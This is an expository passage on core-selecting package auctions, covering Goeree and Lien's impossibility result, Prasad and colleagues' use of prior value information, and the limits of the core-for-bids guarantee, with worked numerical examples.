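Prasad and colleagues found a limited way around Goeree and Lien's impossibility theorem, which assumes that any bidder might place no value on the goods. If the auctioneer knows otherwise, it can charge the higher minimum payments described earlier instead of Vickrey's. Bidders then have no reason to lie, because these payments depend on prior information and the other bidders' reports.

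Suppose the auctioneer knows licence A is worth at least 5.5 to bidder 1 and B is worth at least 4.5 to bidder 2. When the true values are 7, 6 and 10, the higher payments are 5.5 and 4.5, so the outcome is in the core and bidding honestly is still best. If bidder 3's value were 11, the payments would stay the same and bidder 3 could block them. Prasad and colleagues prove that honest bidding and the core are compatible only if these higher payments are in the core.

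In their simulated auctions, this information moved an honest auction's outcome from outside the core to inside it in only 2% of cases when the auctioneer knew one fact about each bidder, and in about 4% when it knew sixteen. They assume the information is correct. If licence A were really worth only 5 to bidder 1, charging 5.5 would drive away bidder 1, who should have won.

### A check on bids or a promise about values

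One can defend a core-selecting auction purely as a check on bids. Prasad and colleagues note that no group can then make a meaningful complaint based on what its members bid. If bidders 1 and 2 report 4.9 each and lose, they can't object that the auctioneer turned down a better offer, because they never made one. Neither this defence nor the protection against bidding under false names requires a theory of how bidders behave.

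The argument that core outcomes last is more demanding because it requires that nobody wants to abandon the result for another deal after the auction, and what people want depends on their values. Day and Milgrom concede that their comparison with stable matching fully applies only if the auction really produces core outcomes, which depends on the participants' strategies. Goeree and Lien add that in equilibrium the auctioneer can infer bidders' values from their bids. If the auctioneer knows that small bidders bid 1.72 below their values, it can tell from bids of 5.28 and 4.28 that bidders 1 and 2 would together have paid more than the 9.57 it got from bidder 3.

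In package auctions with complements, an auction can't generally guarantee an outcome that is in the core for bidders' true values, so regulators shouldn't cite that property as a reason for choosing one. A core-selecting auction does guarantee an outcome in the core for the submitted bids, but this guarantee is weak. An auction in which winners pay what they bid always meets it, however far the bids are from the values. Choosing between core-selecting rules, or between any of them and Vickrey, requires a judgement about how bidders will respond to each rule.

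In Goeree and Lien's model, the nearest-to-Vickrey rule reduces total value by 2% and revenue by 9%. A government that wants to avoid having to explain a sale at a price of zero might accept those losses. A seller that cares mainly about average revenue should choose the rule only if it has reason to expect correlated values or bidders who shade their bids less than the theory predicts. It has to judge this before it sees any bids.
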